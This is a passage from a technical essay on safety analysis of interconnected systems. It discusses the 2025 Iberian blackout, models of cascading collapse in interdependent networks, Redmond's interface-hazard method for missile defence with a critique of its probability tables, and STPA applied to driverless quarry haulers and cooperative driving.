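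### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, spread through high voltage, which had never before caused a blackout in Europe. Forty-nine experts from grid operators and regulators published their findings in March 2026 in the *Expert Panel Final Report* of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

The sequence depends on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth to sustain electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Too much of it in one area raises the voltage there. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce a surplus, which can be absorbed by generators or by shunt reactors, large coils that operators can connect when needed.

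Voltage in Spain had varied noticeably since 10:30 that morning. Around noon, power began to swing back and forth across the European grid, and the Spanish and French operators calmed the swings by following an agreed protocol. Their measures reduced the load on some lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Operators had also disconnected shunt reactors when the swings briefly lowered the voltage. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and staff had no time to connect the rest because they had to switch the reactors by hand.

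| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators in Granada disconnect (355 megawatts) |
| 12:33:16 | Generators in Badajoz disconnect (727 megawatts) |
| 12:33:17 | Generators in five provinces disconnect (928 megawatts) |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Iberia loses synchronism with the rest of continental Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

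According to the trade publication Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand. The three groups of generators in the table produced 2,010 megawatts, less than 8 percent of that. The European grid keeps reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, so the missing power alone should not have brought the system down. But these plants had also been absorbing reactive power. When they disconnected, voltage rose for the remaining plants, and more of them disconnected, as did small generators such as household solar panels.

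Both countries had automatic schemes that cut off customers in an emergency, but engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of generation. The schemes couldn't stop this collapse, and cutting demand tends to raise voltage further because it leaves lines more lightly loaded.

Spain also allowed its 400-kilovolt network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left very little margin between normal and dangerous voltage. According to *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, a summary by the Bavarian innovation agency Bayern Innovativ, the rules let generators disconnect at 435 or 440. A grid operator could therefore be within its limit when a plant owner was already entitled to disconnect. As with the Patriot battery and the Tornado, each limit is defensible by itself, and an analyst would see the hazard only by comparing the two.

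### Who caused the Iberian blackout?

ENTSO-E's panel found no single root cause and left questions of liability to national authorities, but it identified specific shortcomings. Some conventional generators did not meet a requirement to keep their reactive power in line with a reference value at least 75 percent of the time, although the panel acknowledged that they might have been exempt. The rule did not specify how fast a generator had to respond, and owners paid no penalty for missing the target. Many plants had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the needs of the grid. Many wind and solar plants kept reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they did not respond to voltage.

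The panel also ruled out some popular explanations, including a lack of inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism even with much more inertia. According to Science Media Centre Spain, ENTSO-E's board chair told reporters that the problem was voltage control, regardless of the type of generation.

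Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, denied any wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. Red Eléctrica and the Spanish regulator each had a representative on the panel, but its two leaders came from grid operators in Austria and Hungary that the blackout did not affect.

The blackout came from a combination of many factors, so even a panel with no ties to Spain would have struggled to name one culprit. If several of those factors had to coincide, correcting any one of them might have prevented the blackout, and each owner can truthfully say that its conduct would have been harmless in other circumstances. A court can still find that somebody broke a rule, but it is more useful for an engineer to know which correction is cheapest and most reliable, and that correction may not involve the party most at fault.

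### Eight cases and three proposed methods

Carhart and colleagues chose eight infrastructure failures from a longer list of sixteen, looking for emergent behavior that crossed from one sector to another.

| Event | How the trouble spread |
|---|---|
| Howard Street Tunnel fire, Baltimore, 2001 | A freight train fire melted Internet cables and broke a water main above the tunnel |
| North American blackout, 2003 | The loss of power stopped water pumps, fuel pumps and trains |
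| Buncefield fuel depot explosion, England, 2005 | The blast damaged a nearby data center that held hospital records, and rumors of shortages set off panic buying of fuel |
| Gloucestershire floods, England, 2007 | Some 420,000 people lost treated water; earlier flood defenses may have made the flooding worse |
| Superstorm Sandy, New York, 2012 | Power cuts and fuel shortages slowed each other's repair |
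| Storm Desmond, northern England, 2015 | A flooded substation cut off phones, card payments and home dialysis |
| Low grid frequency, UK, August 2019 | Trains shut down after a brief disturbance |
| Signal failure, south London, December 2019 | A 20-second voltage surge shut down rail signals, but the backup supplies were set to start only if power was lost |

They count a failure as emergent only if it is the loss of something that several systems provide together, such as a heated home. If a water treatment plant stops, that is a failure of the water system, however long the chain of events that led to it. Several of their cases only partly meet this definition. They concede that most of the analysis of the 2003 blackout concerns the power system itself, and that the London signal failure probably shows no more than "very weak emergence".

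The cases are evidence that owners do not know how their networks depend on one another, but weaker evidence that nobody could have found out. In Baltimore, for example, the city did not know about a void in the tunnel wall directly below its water main, and its records put a sewer 19 feet underground when it was at 8 feet. Better sharing of drawings would have revealed the void and corrected the sewer's depth.

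Carhart and colleagues object that traditional methods study parts separately, follow causes along a single chain, neglect the wider setting and tend to produce fixes for the last accident. The point about chains is the most convincing. A fault tree cannot return to an event it has already passed, so it has no natural way to represent a loop in which a power cut causes a fuel shortage that prolongs the power cut. But conventional methods could certainly have found an alarm system that failed silently, or trees growing under a power line.

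They propose three alternatives. AcciMap is a diagram that links the physical events of an accident to decisions at each level above them, up to regulators and government. With FRAM, the Functional Resonance Accident Model, analysts describe each activity by its input, output, preconditions, resources, timing and control, then examine how ordinary variations in several activities could combine. STAMP, the theory behind STPA, treats accidents as failures of control, and analysts using it look for missing constraints and feedback.

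None of these three methods was a mature tool for infrastructure in 2020. Analysts had used AcciMap mostly after accidents, and its results varied from one user to another. FRAM had seen little industrial use, and its reliability was unknown because independent teams had not applied it to the same system and compared results. Carhart and colleagues do not test whether any of the three would have found the eight failures they describe in advance. They doubt that prediction can ever be complete, and suggest that at some point money is better spent on coping with surprises than on larger models.

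### A model of sudden collapse

These three methods mostly cannot estimate how much damage two networks can take before both collapse. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev et al., 2010) gives an answer for a highly simplified case. Its motivating example is the 2003 Italian blackout, in which it describes power stations and communications equipment disabling one another.

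The model has two networks with the same number of nodes, for example one of power stations and one of communication servers. Nodes within each network are linked at random, with an average of k links per node. Each power station is paired with one server, and each depends on the other. A node works only if its partner works and it is connected to the largest surviving cluster in its own network.

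Now destroy some power stations at random. Their servers fail, which cuts other servers off from the main communications cluster. Those servers' power stations fail too, which breaks up the power network further, and so on until the damage stops spreading. If p is the fraction of power stations that survive the initial attack, the fraction S of pairs still working at the end satisfies

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

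The term e^(−kS) is the probability that none of a node's links leads to a working node. The expression in parentheses is therefore the probability that at least one does, and it is squared because a pair needs such a link in both networks. The equation for a single network is the same but without the square.

A single network keeps a large connected cluster as long as p, the fraction of nodes that survive an attack, is greater than 1/k, where k is the number of links per node. For two fully coupled networks, the threshold is about 2.4554/k. With four links per node, a single network breaks up when 25 percent of its nodes survive, while the coupled pair breaks up when about 61.4 percent survive. Random damage to 39 percent of the power stations would therefore break up both networks.

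The collapse is also abrupt. If 62 percent of the power stations survive the attack, about 37 percent of all pairs still work at the end, but if only 61 percent survive, no pairs do. A single network that kept 61 percent of its nodes would still have about 54 percent of its original nodes in one connected cluster.

The square explains the jump. Suppose the working cluster has shrunk to 1 percent of the nodes. With four links on average, a node has about a 4 percent chance of being linked to that cluster in one network, but only about a 0.15 percent chance of being linked to it in both. A cluster that small cannot sustain itself, so it shrinks to nothing. The main cluster in a single network has no such minimum size and shrinks gradually as the damage increases.

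### How far the model applies to real grids

Real networks are only partly coupled. Many power stations can run for a while without a data link, and many phone masts have batteries. In *Interdependent Networks*, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) found that collapse is gradual when the share of dependent nodes is below a critical value. Applying this result requires knowing how strong the coupling is, and that changes during an emergency. After Hurricane Sandy, backup batteries kept New York's phone masts running for four to eight hours, so the phone network went from being loosely coupled to the grid in the first hour to being tightly coupled by the next day.

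A more serious objection is that electricity does not behave as the model assumes. A node in the model fails when it loses its partner or its connection to the main cluster. In 2003, the Sammis-Star line was still connected when it went out because too much current was flowing through it. The Spanish generators were also connected until they disconnected because of high voltage. The model also counts everything outside the largest cluster as failed, although a section of a real grid can keep running by itself if its generation matches its demand.

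Korkali and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, compared the simple model with models that represent power flow and the use of communications to control a grid. In all but the most extreme cases, closer coupling between power and communications made the grid less vulnerable, because operators could use the data to limit a cascade.

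Defenders of the simple model can fairly say that it isolates one mechanism and was never meant to simulate a particular grid. That is a good reason to keep its finding that mutual dependence can make a collapse sudden, but it does not justify using 61 percent as a safety margin anywhere. The events in Ohio also support Korkali and colleagues' view of the value of connections. FirstEnergy's operators would have benefited from more data links to their neighbors, provided they could still run the grid when those links failed.

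## Tracing failures across the interfaces between systems

The model of sudden collapse records only whether two nodes have a working link. The observer and the destroyer had a working link, but it carried the wrong position. To find that kind of hazard, an analyst has to know what passes along a link, how it could be wrong and what the receiver would do with it. Redmond developed a method for this in his 2007 thesis and tried it on a simplified version of the US Ballistic Missile Defense System.

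### Five kinds of emergent hazard

Redmond sorts emergent hazards mainly by how harm passes from one constituent system to another. In an interface hazard, one system passes a failure to another over a defined interface, either directly or through a third system. The observer's report of a wrong position is an example. Failures in two systems can also combine in a third and cause a loss there that neither would have caused alone.

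A proximity hazard travels outside any defined interface, for instance as radio energy, rocket exhaust or a stray projectile. Redmond's example is the 1967 fire on the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal, which killed 134 sailors. Citing a NASA report, he says the ship's radar started the fire by causing a short circuit and releasing a weapon from a landing aircraft. A list of the carrier's data links would not have included this path from the radar to the wiring of a bomb rack.

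A resource hazard arises when constituent systems compete for something they share. The resource may run out, as when so many drones fly in one area that they use up the radio bandwidth and one loses its control link. Two systems may also claim the same part of a resource even when there is plenty of it. For example, an automated air traffic system might assign two aircraft the same block of airspace, or two networks that merge might contain machines with the same address.

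Reconfiguration hazards arise while a system of systems is changing its arrangement. Suppose a command center puts an interceptor missile into maintenance mode. A second center then detects an attack, takes control of the interceptor and tries to launch it without knowing it is in maintenance mode. Either center could have handled the missile safely if it had had control throughout.

In an interoperability hazard, the receiver interprets a message differently from the sender, although neither has failed. For example, some systems measure bearings from true north, some from magnetic north and some from due east. If the sender and receiver use different conventions, a bearing that is correct for the sender points the receiver's weapon in the wrong direction.

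Redmond's method handles only interface hazards. He says that his list of hazard classes is incomplete and that the other classes will need perhaps four more techniques, though one technique might cover several classes. Leaving out interoperability hazards is a serious gap because they include the UK flight-plan failure, in which Eurocontrol sent a correct waypoint name and the NATS software matched it to a different place. Under Redmond's method, each team identifies which of its own outputs could be wrong, so the analysis could have missed this failure because Eurocontrol's output was correct.

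The classes are also hard to apply consistently. *Hazard Analysis on a System of Systems using the Hazard Ontology*, by Adach, Ali and colleagues, describes three hazards at an automated quarry and assigns each to one of Redmond's classes. In one, a wheel loader malfunctions and sends outdated data, and a dump truck hits it. The paper calls this an interoperability hazard, but a malfunction that spreads over a data link also fits Redmond's definition of an interface hazard. In another, a dump truck loses its wireless signal and an excavator runs into it. The paper calls this a reconfiguration hazard, which fits only if losing a signal counts as a change of configuration. If each class has its own technique, two teams that classify a hazard differently could each leave it to the other.

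### Can connecting systems create a new kind of loss?

Redmond thinks connecting systems creates no new kinds of loss, because he sees a loss as escaped energy and connecting systems adds no source of energy. His method therefore takes each system's list of losses from the owner's existing safety analysis and works back from those losses to find the chains that lead to them. It doesn't look for chains that lead to a loss no owner has listed.

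For weapons the claim mostly holds. A missile that could hit a friendly building because of bad data from outside could also hit it because of an error on board. But even Redmond's own list of losses for missile defense leaves out an enemy missile getting through. The 35 losses, spread over nine of the eleven systems, all involve radiation, missile exhaust, a laser or a missile coming down in the wrong place. Preventing an enemy warhead from exploding on its target is the purpose of the whole system, even if one could class a failed interception as poor performance and say that the energy belongs to the enemy. If a false report sent the available interceptors after a harmless object while a real warhead passed, the losses found by Redmond's search would not include the city that the warhead hit.

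The premise about energy is even weaker outside the military. Redmond writes that most systems control or produce some form of energy, then reasons as if all of them did. But connecting two systems can disclose private information without releasing any energy. For example, a hospital research database might store diagnoses under patient numbers, while a billing system stores names under the same numbers. Neither system alone reveals who has which illness. Once they are connected, anyone with access to both can find out.

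Later work in the field defines loss more broadly. Adach and colleagues include significant financial loss in their definition of a mishap. *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA*, by Muram, Javed and Punnekkat, analyzes "mission failure" alongside human injury and machine damage. Redmond's claim is a reasonable shortcut for physical damage that each constituent could do by itself. For anything else, someone has to list the losses for the whole system of systems before the search begins. The rest of his method can still work with that change, provided the analyst can say which system's inputs would lead to each added loss.

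### From separate models to a hazard chain

The analyst first lists every system that might take part, then makes a table showing, for each pair, whether the two could ever connect and whether one or many of each kind could be involved. Military networks change with weather, geography and orders, so Redmond records all possible connections, including unlikely ones, instead of only those in use on a particular day.

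Next, the teams agree on a vocabulary. Every message has a path (a data network or a voice channel), a type (command, data or response) and a name, such as "target track". The teams also agree on guide words. Message names need to be consistent because a computer will later match one system's outputs to another's inputs. If one team writes "Target Location" and another writes "Location of Target", the computer can miss the connection.

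Each team then makes a model of its own system in isolation. It treats the system as a black box and records three things:

- the losses the system can cause;
- the links from a faulty input to a loss or to a faulty output;
- the faulty outputs that failures inside the system can produce.

The team finds the links by applying every guide word to every input and asking what would happen, without considering whether any other system could really send such an input. It finds the faulty outputs by applying the same guide words to its system's outputs.

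One of the chains in Redmond's trial runs through three systems. The Airborne Laser was an aircraft with a weapon and missile-detecting sensors. In this chain, it sends data to a command center, which sends data to an Aegis destroyer, a warship with its own missiles. The relevant entries in the three models are below, with probabilities chosen here for illustration.

| Model | Entry | Probability |
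|---|---|---|
| Airborne Laser | An internal fault makes it report a friendly object as a threat | Occasional |
| Command center | If it receives a wrong target type, it passes the wrong type on | Frequent |
| Aegis destroyer | If it receives a wrong target type, its missile hits a friendly system | Probable |

The laser's team can write its entry without knowing what a destroyer does. The search starts from the loss in the last row and finds the faulty input that leads to it. It then looks through the table of connections for any system that could send the destroyer that input, which here is the command center. Next it looks for what would make the command center send a wrong target type, and it continues backward until it reaches a fault inside some system. The result resembles a fault tree, but a computer assembles it from entries written by teams that may never have met.

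The consequence of the chain is simply the consequence of the loss at its end. For the probability, Redmond uses the five levels of the US military safety standard. Over the life of the equipment, "frequent" means more than 1 in 10, "probable" 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, "occasional" 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, "remote" 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, and "improbable" less than 1 in a million. Every link in the chain has to occur, so he combines the levels two at a time:

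| Levels of the two events | Level of both together |
|---|---|
| Frequent with any level | The other event's level |
| Two probable events | Occasional |
| Probable with occasional, or two occasional events | Remote |
| Probable with remote | Remote |
| Occasional with remote, or two remote events | Improbable |
| Improbable with any level | Improbable |

In the example, combining likelihoods of "occasional" and "frequent" gives "occasional", and combining "occasional" and "probable" gives "remote". In the trial, this chain also received a likelihood of "remote", with its consequences rated "catastrophic".

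Dividing the work this way suits independent owners better than a joint HAZOP does. An owner that would never share its design files might still agree to list what its system sends and how those outputs could go wrong. However, it would have to admit that its outputs can be wrong and estimate how often, mostly for other people's benefit. A defense program can require this by contract, but in a collaborative system of systems, the central body would have to offer something in return.

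### The missile-defense trial

Redmond modeled eleven systems: radars, space-based sensors, several kinds of interceptor, the Airborne Laser, the Aegis destroyer and the command center that joins them. He worked out their failures from their published roles and simplified them to keep the job manageable. The vocabulary had only seven message names. He also wrote the software, about 5,500 lines, over two months. It tried every combination of systems in a few simple chain patterns instead of carrying out the full backward search.

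The program found 364 interface hazards. Many were near duplicates, since almost any sensor could send the same wrong message to almost any weapon, and Redmond recommends that an improved version group them. The most serious kind was identifying a friendly object as a threat. This danger was already known from the Patriot losses four years earlier, and he assumes that program managers were already working on it. He thinks the useful result is the large number of ways it could happen.

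He then added an imaginary sensor that detects missile launches. It connected only to the command center, and its model contained a single faulty output, a report of a launch that had not happened. He did not have to edit any of the other eleven models, and the program found 18 more hazards. In one, the false report leads the command center to order an interceptor to fire, and the exhaust injures people near the launcher.

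That update was easy because the new sensor behaved like the old ones, using a message name the command center already knew. If operators had begun to treat the new sensor's reports as confirmation of other sensors' reports, someone would have had to revise the command center's model too.

Redmond concludes that the technique is effective, but his trial supports only the more modest conclusion that a program can assemble chains from separately written models. Each of the 364 hazards was already implicit in the links he had typed in, so finding them shows that the software worked. He argues that the unrepresentative data do not affect the validity of the case study. That is fair for testing whether the program runs, but the data matter a great deal in judging whether it would find the hazards of the real system.

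Nobody checked the search against a list of known hazards or a conventional HAZOP to see what it missed. One person wrote all eleven models, so the trial did not require separate organizations to use the same words and make similar judgments, which is probably the hardest part of the method in practice.

### Too many combinations

Automating the search does not reduce the work that comes before it. A team that applies ten guide words to each of a system's ten inputs has 100 single deviations to consider, which might take a few days. But some losses happen only when two inputs are wrong at once, especially in a system that checks one input against another.

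Redmond counts 9,000 combinations of two inputs and 720,000 of three. These figures count each pair twice and each triple six times. If the order of the faults doesn't matter, there are 4,500 pairs and 120,000 triples. At one minute each, the pairs for one system would take 75 hours and the triples 2,000 hours, or about a working year. An engineer has to think about each combination, because a computer cannot determine what a destroyer's crew would do with a late target track and a missing target type until someone has supplied that information.

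In practice the team will look at single faults and a selection of pairs. When faults are examined one at a time, a system with a good cross-check will seem to have no dangerous inputs, because no single fault gets past the check. But the check is worthless if both inputs come from the same faulty source. When choosing pairs, it therefore makes sense to start with inputs that the receiver checks against each other, and to ask whether anything upstream could corrupt both.

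### Paths that nobody listed

The table of connections can also miss failures, because it lists only the connections the designers intended. In *Irrational System Behavior in a System of Systems*, Van Bossuyt, O'Halloran and Arlitt (2018) try to address this by starting from what could physically leave a system. They call a failure an "irrationality initiator" if it begins with one system emitting something unexpected that triggers a failure in another. The emission may follow a normal connection or reach a part of the other system that has none.

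Van Bossuyt and colleagues start their procedure with a general catalog of flows of material, energy and signals. The analyst treats the neighboring system as a black box that might emit any of them, and removes the ones that existing analyses already cover. If a remaining flow looks impossible, the analyst tries to think of a way it could happen, however outlandish. The analyst then assigns each flow a probability, using three times the highest known probability for any flow on the list when a flow's own probability is unknown. If the resulting chain still ranks low, it probably needs no further work. If it ranks at the top, that is a reason to look for better data.

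An analyst of the Forrestal who worked through the catalog would at least have considered radio energy. But the procedure also produces a long list of strange possibilities, most of which will not turn out to be real hazards. Van Bossuyt and colleagues demonstrate it on an invented convoy of autonomous supply vehicles with invented probabilities, so their example cannot show how often the procedure would find a real hazard that a conventional analysis had missed.

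### When can the search stop?

Command centers can pass data to one another, so a chain of events could continue forever. Redmond argues that the search can stop at five events, because each further event makes the whole chain less likely, and by the fifth even a chain of frequent events is improbable. Whoever accepts the residual risk would then know that any chain left unexamined in the models is improbable.

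Redmond restricts this rule to tables in which two frequent events combine to something less than frequent. The table in his main text, condensed above, doesn't qualify because two frequent events combine to frequent, so even a chain of fifty would rate as frequent. An appendix offers four versions of the table, and Redmond names two as satisfying the rule. Only one does, because in the other, five frequent events combine to remote and adding more never lowers the rating further.

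For tables like the one in his main text, Redmond suggests extending the search to four steps past the number of frequent events in the model. This also fails. When four probable events follow a run of frequent ones, the rating falls to probable, then occasional, then remote, and stays at remote however many further probable events follow.

A frequent event has a probability above 1 in 10. If five such events are independent, the probability that all of them happen is above 1 in 100,000, which is at least ten times too high to count as improbable. If each has a probability of 90 percent, the chain has a probability of about 59 percent. Links with such high probabilities are normal in the middle of a chain. For the command center's link, the probability is the chance that the center passes on a wrong target type once it has received one. A center that relays data reliably will also relay wrong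 data reliably, so it makes little difference to the chain's probability whether there are two such relays or six.

The tables introduce a further error because they round after every step, which makes the result depend on the order in which events are combined. For a chain of one probable event and two occasional ones, combining the probable event with an occasional one first gives a rating of "improbable", while combining the two occasional events first gives "remote". Redmond assumes that the order does not matter, which is true when multiplying numbers but not when looking up rounded levels. Software could avoid this error by multiplying numerical estimates and converting only the final result to a level.

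Even a working stopping rule would limit only the probability of each unexamined chain, but the person who accepts the residual risk needs to know the probability of all of them together. If every faulty output can reach five other systems, a single fault can start 15,625 different chains of six steps. With a limit of 1 in a million for each chain, the combined probability for that one fault could be as high as 1.6 percent. The real total might be far lower because many of these chains share steps, but the rule can't be used to tell whether it is. Van Bossuyt and colleagues recommend adding up the failure probabilities from their analysis and the conventional one, which at least produces an overall figure.

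Redmond states that no depth of search will find a hazard that is missing from the models. To reduce this part of the residual risk, he recommends experienced engineers, suitable guide words and thorough work on inputs and outputs. These measures are sensible but do not yield an estimate of the risk. An honest residual-risk statement for this method would report the chains found, give an upper limit for the total of those not searched, and say that the risk from hazards missing from the models is unknown.

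### Quarries and mines

Researchers at Mälardalen University in Sweden have worked on the same problem at quarries and mines, where driverless trucks share the site with people. Muram and colleagues studied an electric quarry in which autonomous haulers carry rock between two crushers and a central server assigns their routes. They divided the site into eight systems, applied guide words to each, and used the results to build fault trees.

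Much of their HAZOP concerns messages. If a wheel loader's position reaches a hauler late, for instance because of a lost GPS signal, the hauler may not keep a safe distance. If the hauler receives the wrong route, it may drive into an area where people are working. Muram and colleagues also include problems outside the interfaces, such as a dirty camera lens, bad weather, a poor road surface and a person who walks into the loading area. It is not obvious where a pedestrian would fit in Redmond's analysis, which treats systems as black boxes.

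They judge communication failure to be the most vulnerable event in their fault trees, but give no probabilities to support the ranking. Like Redmond, they do not estimate what they missed. Some of their remedies are also poorly matched to the causes. For example, a hauler can get the wrong route when a person gives a wrong command and the server fails to detect it. For this hazard they recommend an efficient networking protocol, which would still deliver the wrong command. A check on whether the route enters a restricted area would address the cause.

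The quarry study needed people who could examine the whole site together. Ali and Punnekkat, in *Composite Hazard Analysis of System of Systems for Mixed-traffic Automation*, instead combine analyses that separate teams have already made. Their technique, CompHAT, comes from earlier work by Ali, Hussain and Hong (2022), in *SafeSoCPS*. It takes each constituent's fault trees, FMEA tables and event trees (diagrams that trace what could follow from a single failure) and feeds them to a program that looks for three relationships:

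- A fault in one system affects another system.
- Two faults have the same consequence.
- A safeguard in one system can also counter a fault in another.

The program draws these relationships as a graph, which an engineer can use to follow a fault forward to its effects or trace a loss back to its causes.

Ali and Punnekkat tried this on a plan to let autonomous machines and human-driven vehicles use the same mine tunnel. In one chain, the traffic management system fails because its software is out of date, the autonomous machines lose contact with it, and a collision follows. In another, an incorrect command from the same system sends a human-driven vehicle into a zone where autonomous machines are operating. The full graph can have hundreds of nodes, so the program also lets the engineer extract the part around a single fault.

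Adach and colleagues call the results strong evidence that CompHAT is effective at finding faults within and between systems. The examples show that it can connect faults from different teams' documents. But they report neither a count of hazards nor a comparison with another method, so the evidence is about as limited as Redmond's. Adach and colleagues also point out that CompHAT assumes the hazard documents for every constituent are available, and that it accepts only three kinds of analysis. The first restriction is more serious where owners are independent, because a hazard analysis lists an owner's weaknesses, which the owner may not want to share.

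Reusing existing documents saves a lot of work, but it also carries over the original teams' judgments about what was unimportant. The observer's team might have classed a wrong position report as poor performance and left it out of its hazard analysis. CompHAT would then have nothing to connect to the destroyer. Redmond's method requires the team to apply every guide word to every output, whether or not the team thinks the output can hurt anyone. The extra work seems worth it for hazards of this kind.

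The mine example also shows how a graph can make a safeguard look more effective than it would be in practice. The graph marks an emergency stop as a countermeasure to collisions for both kinds of vehicle. Yet Ali and Punnekkat note in their description of the mine that the safety controller cannot send the stop command to autonomous machines that have lost contact with the traffic management system. The lost connection both makes a collision more likely and disables the protection against it. An engineer who saw only the countermeasure link might mark the hazard as covered. To show this dependency, the graph would also have to link each safeguard to the equipment it needs to work.

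## Analyzing divided control with STPA

Redmond's search works backward from a loss until it reaches a fault inside some system, but some accidents involve no such fault. In coastal Washington state, a car rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries with the engines off, the ferries' movement triggered the devices. Ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks. Leveson and Thomas (2018) use this case in their handbook on STPA, which looks for unsafe control as well as failed parts.

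### Safety as a control problem

STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model that treats safety as an emergent property. In this model, engineers maintain safety by enforcing constraints on how a system behaves, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A system can violate a constraint because a part breaks, a requirement is flawed, or two working parts are incompatible.

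STAMP describes a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller (a person, a program or an organization) sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its actions using a process model, which consists of its beliefs about the state of the process and its surroundings, or stored values if the controller is software.

Accidents can happen when a process model is wrong. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev airliner landed softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers, which help slow the aircraft, would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forward, and it ran into a highway embankment.

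### A hauler with two controllers

To illustrate the steps of STPA, we use a quarry described in *How to Analyze the Safety of Concepts for a System-of-Systems?* by Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat. A server controls up to eight driverless haulers, and an operator with a handheld remote control can take over one hauler at a time, for instance to remove it for maintenance. The control room and the remote control each have an emergency stop, but each stop works only on haulers connected to its own side. For this example, we assume that the quarry company runs the server and an independent maintenance contractor supplies and operates the remote control.

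The first step is to define the losses and hazards. Leveson and Thomas define a loss as anything stakeholders find unacceptable, including a leak of sensitive information, so STPA does not depend on Redmond's idea of escaped energy. The losses here are injury to people and damage to equipment. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. The hazards here include a hauler coming too close to a person and a hauler moving when nobody can stop it. Reversing the second hazard gives the constraint that someone must always be able to stop a moving hauler.

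The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram with controllers above the processes they control. Commands run downward and feedback runs upward. In the quarry:

- The server sends the hauler driving commands and a command that releases it from the fleet. The hauler reports its position and status.
- The contractor's operator sends driving and stop commands, and can see the hauler.
- Neither controller has authority over the other. The operator sends the server a request for the hauler, and the server acknowledges that it has released it.

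The diagram alone can expose a flaw. Here, the server receives no message that the remote control has connected to the hauler. The same gap appears in the simplified message sequence that Baumgart and colleagues draw for one of their two designs.

In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, which are actions that lead to a hazard in a particular context. An action can be unsafe in four ways.

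| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not provide it | The operator does not send "stop" when a person is in the path of a hauler under remote control |
| The controller provides it | The server sends a driving command while a mechanic is working on the hauler |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The server releases a moving hauler before the remote control has connected |
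| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The operator keeps the hauler driving after it reaches an area where people are working |

Leveson and Thomas call these four categories provably complete, but an analysis that uses them can still be incomplete because the analyst has to think of the contexts. Each context must describe the actual situation. If the controller has a mistaken belief about that situation, the belief belongs in the fourth step, as a possible cause.

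In that last step, the analyst writes loss scenarios. These explain why a controller might take an unsafe action, or why a process might not carry out a safe one, for instance because a radio link drops a stop command.

Suppose, for the early release in the third row, that a hauler follows its last command until it receives another. The server's designers expected the remote control to connect within a second of the acknowledgment, as it always had. The contractor then updates the remote control so that its operator must check that the area is clear before connecting, which takes 20 seconds. A hauler moving at 18 kilometers an hour travels 100 meters in that time, and neither emergency stop works on it. No part has failed, and the contractor's change was meant to improve safety.

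A HAZOP team might find this by applying the guide word "late" to the connection message, but only if the team knew that the server's designers expected a connection within a second, because the message is on time by the contractor's standards. STPA has an advantage here because its instructions specifically include considering each controller's model of the others.

The analyst can now turn the unsafe action into a constraint that the server must not release a moving hauler until the remote control has connected. To enforce this constraint, the quarry company needs a new message from the contractor's equipment or from the hauler. A simpler constraint is that a hauler must stop by itself whenever no controller is connected. Constraints of this kind are especially valuable when systems have independent owners, because the quarry company can enforce this one without the contractor's help and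 it will still hold after the contractor's next update.

### When nobody owns the whole control structure

Leveson and Thomas recommend that the system include the parts its designers have some control over. Engineers then assign responsibilities to each controller. In a collaborative system of systems, nobody can do this for all the constituents. Each owner draws a boundary around its own equipment, which leaves the other owners' controllers outside.

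*Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis in the Context of Cooperative Driving* (Oscarsson, Stolz-Sundnes et al., 2016), an early use of STPA in this field, analyzes a control module that KTH, a university in Stockholm, was building for a competition. Ten university teams were due to enter vehicles that would exchange radio messages to merge convoys and cross junctions. The KTH team identified nine control loops and, in two workshops, 98 unsafe control actions. In one of these actions, the module switches on cooperative cruise control without specifying which vehicle to follow.

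The analysis treated the other teams' vehicles as sources of messages outside the system. Its seven hazards all concerned KTH's own vehicle, such as following the vehicle in front too closely or braking too hard. None covered a crash between two other vehicles after a wrong message from KTH's vehicle. The observer's team in the destroyer example overlooked the same kind of hazard. KTH could have added this hazard to its list, but to trace the causes, it would have needed to know how the other vehicles used its messages.

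Feedback between owners may not exist. STPA is good at finding this problem because missing feedback is one of the standard causes an analyst considers. An analyst using it would have found the missing feedback at Überlingen, where the Zurich controller did not know about the TCAS advice before the collision.

Changes in membership also add work. If three controllers share a process and each needs a belief about what each of the others will do, the analyst has six beliefs to check. With ten controllers, there are 90. The analyst can reduce the number by drawing one box for each role, such as "maintenance contractor", instead of one for each company. But this hides differences between companies, and in the quarry the danger depended on how long one contractor's remote control took to connect.

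### Is STPA limited to static systems?

In *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Baumgart and Punnekkat applied STPA to the quarry handover and found 15 unsafe control actions in their first session. They consider the method useful but "essentially suitable to static monolithic systems". They object mainly that it examines one control action at a time and leaves the constituents' states out of the control structure. They say this makes it impossible to find hazards that involve a combination of actions, a cascade of failures or a change of state.

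They would add three checks:

- whether the constituents agree on the state of the whole system
- whether messages that each look correct can lead to a deadlock, in which each side waits for the other
- whether the system can actually reach the states its designers consider safe

They propose formal models for these checks, such as Petri nets. A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move between states to show which combinations of states can occur.

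STPA can find some hazards that depend on a combination of controller states or failures. Leveson and Thomas allow the context of an unsafe action to include the states of controllers and their earlier actions. The early release of the hauler, for example, is unsafe because of the state of the remote control. Oscarsson and colleagues also found a scenario in which the radio link and the car's own sensing of nearby vehicles both had to fail at once.

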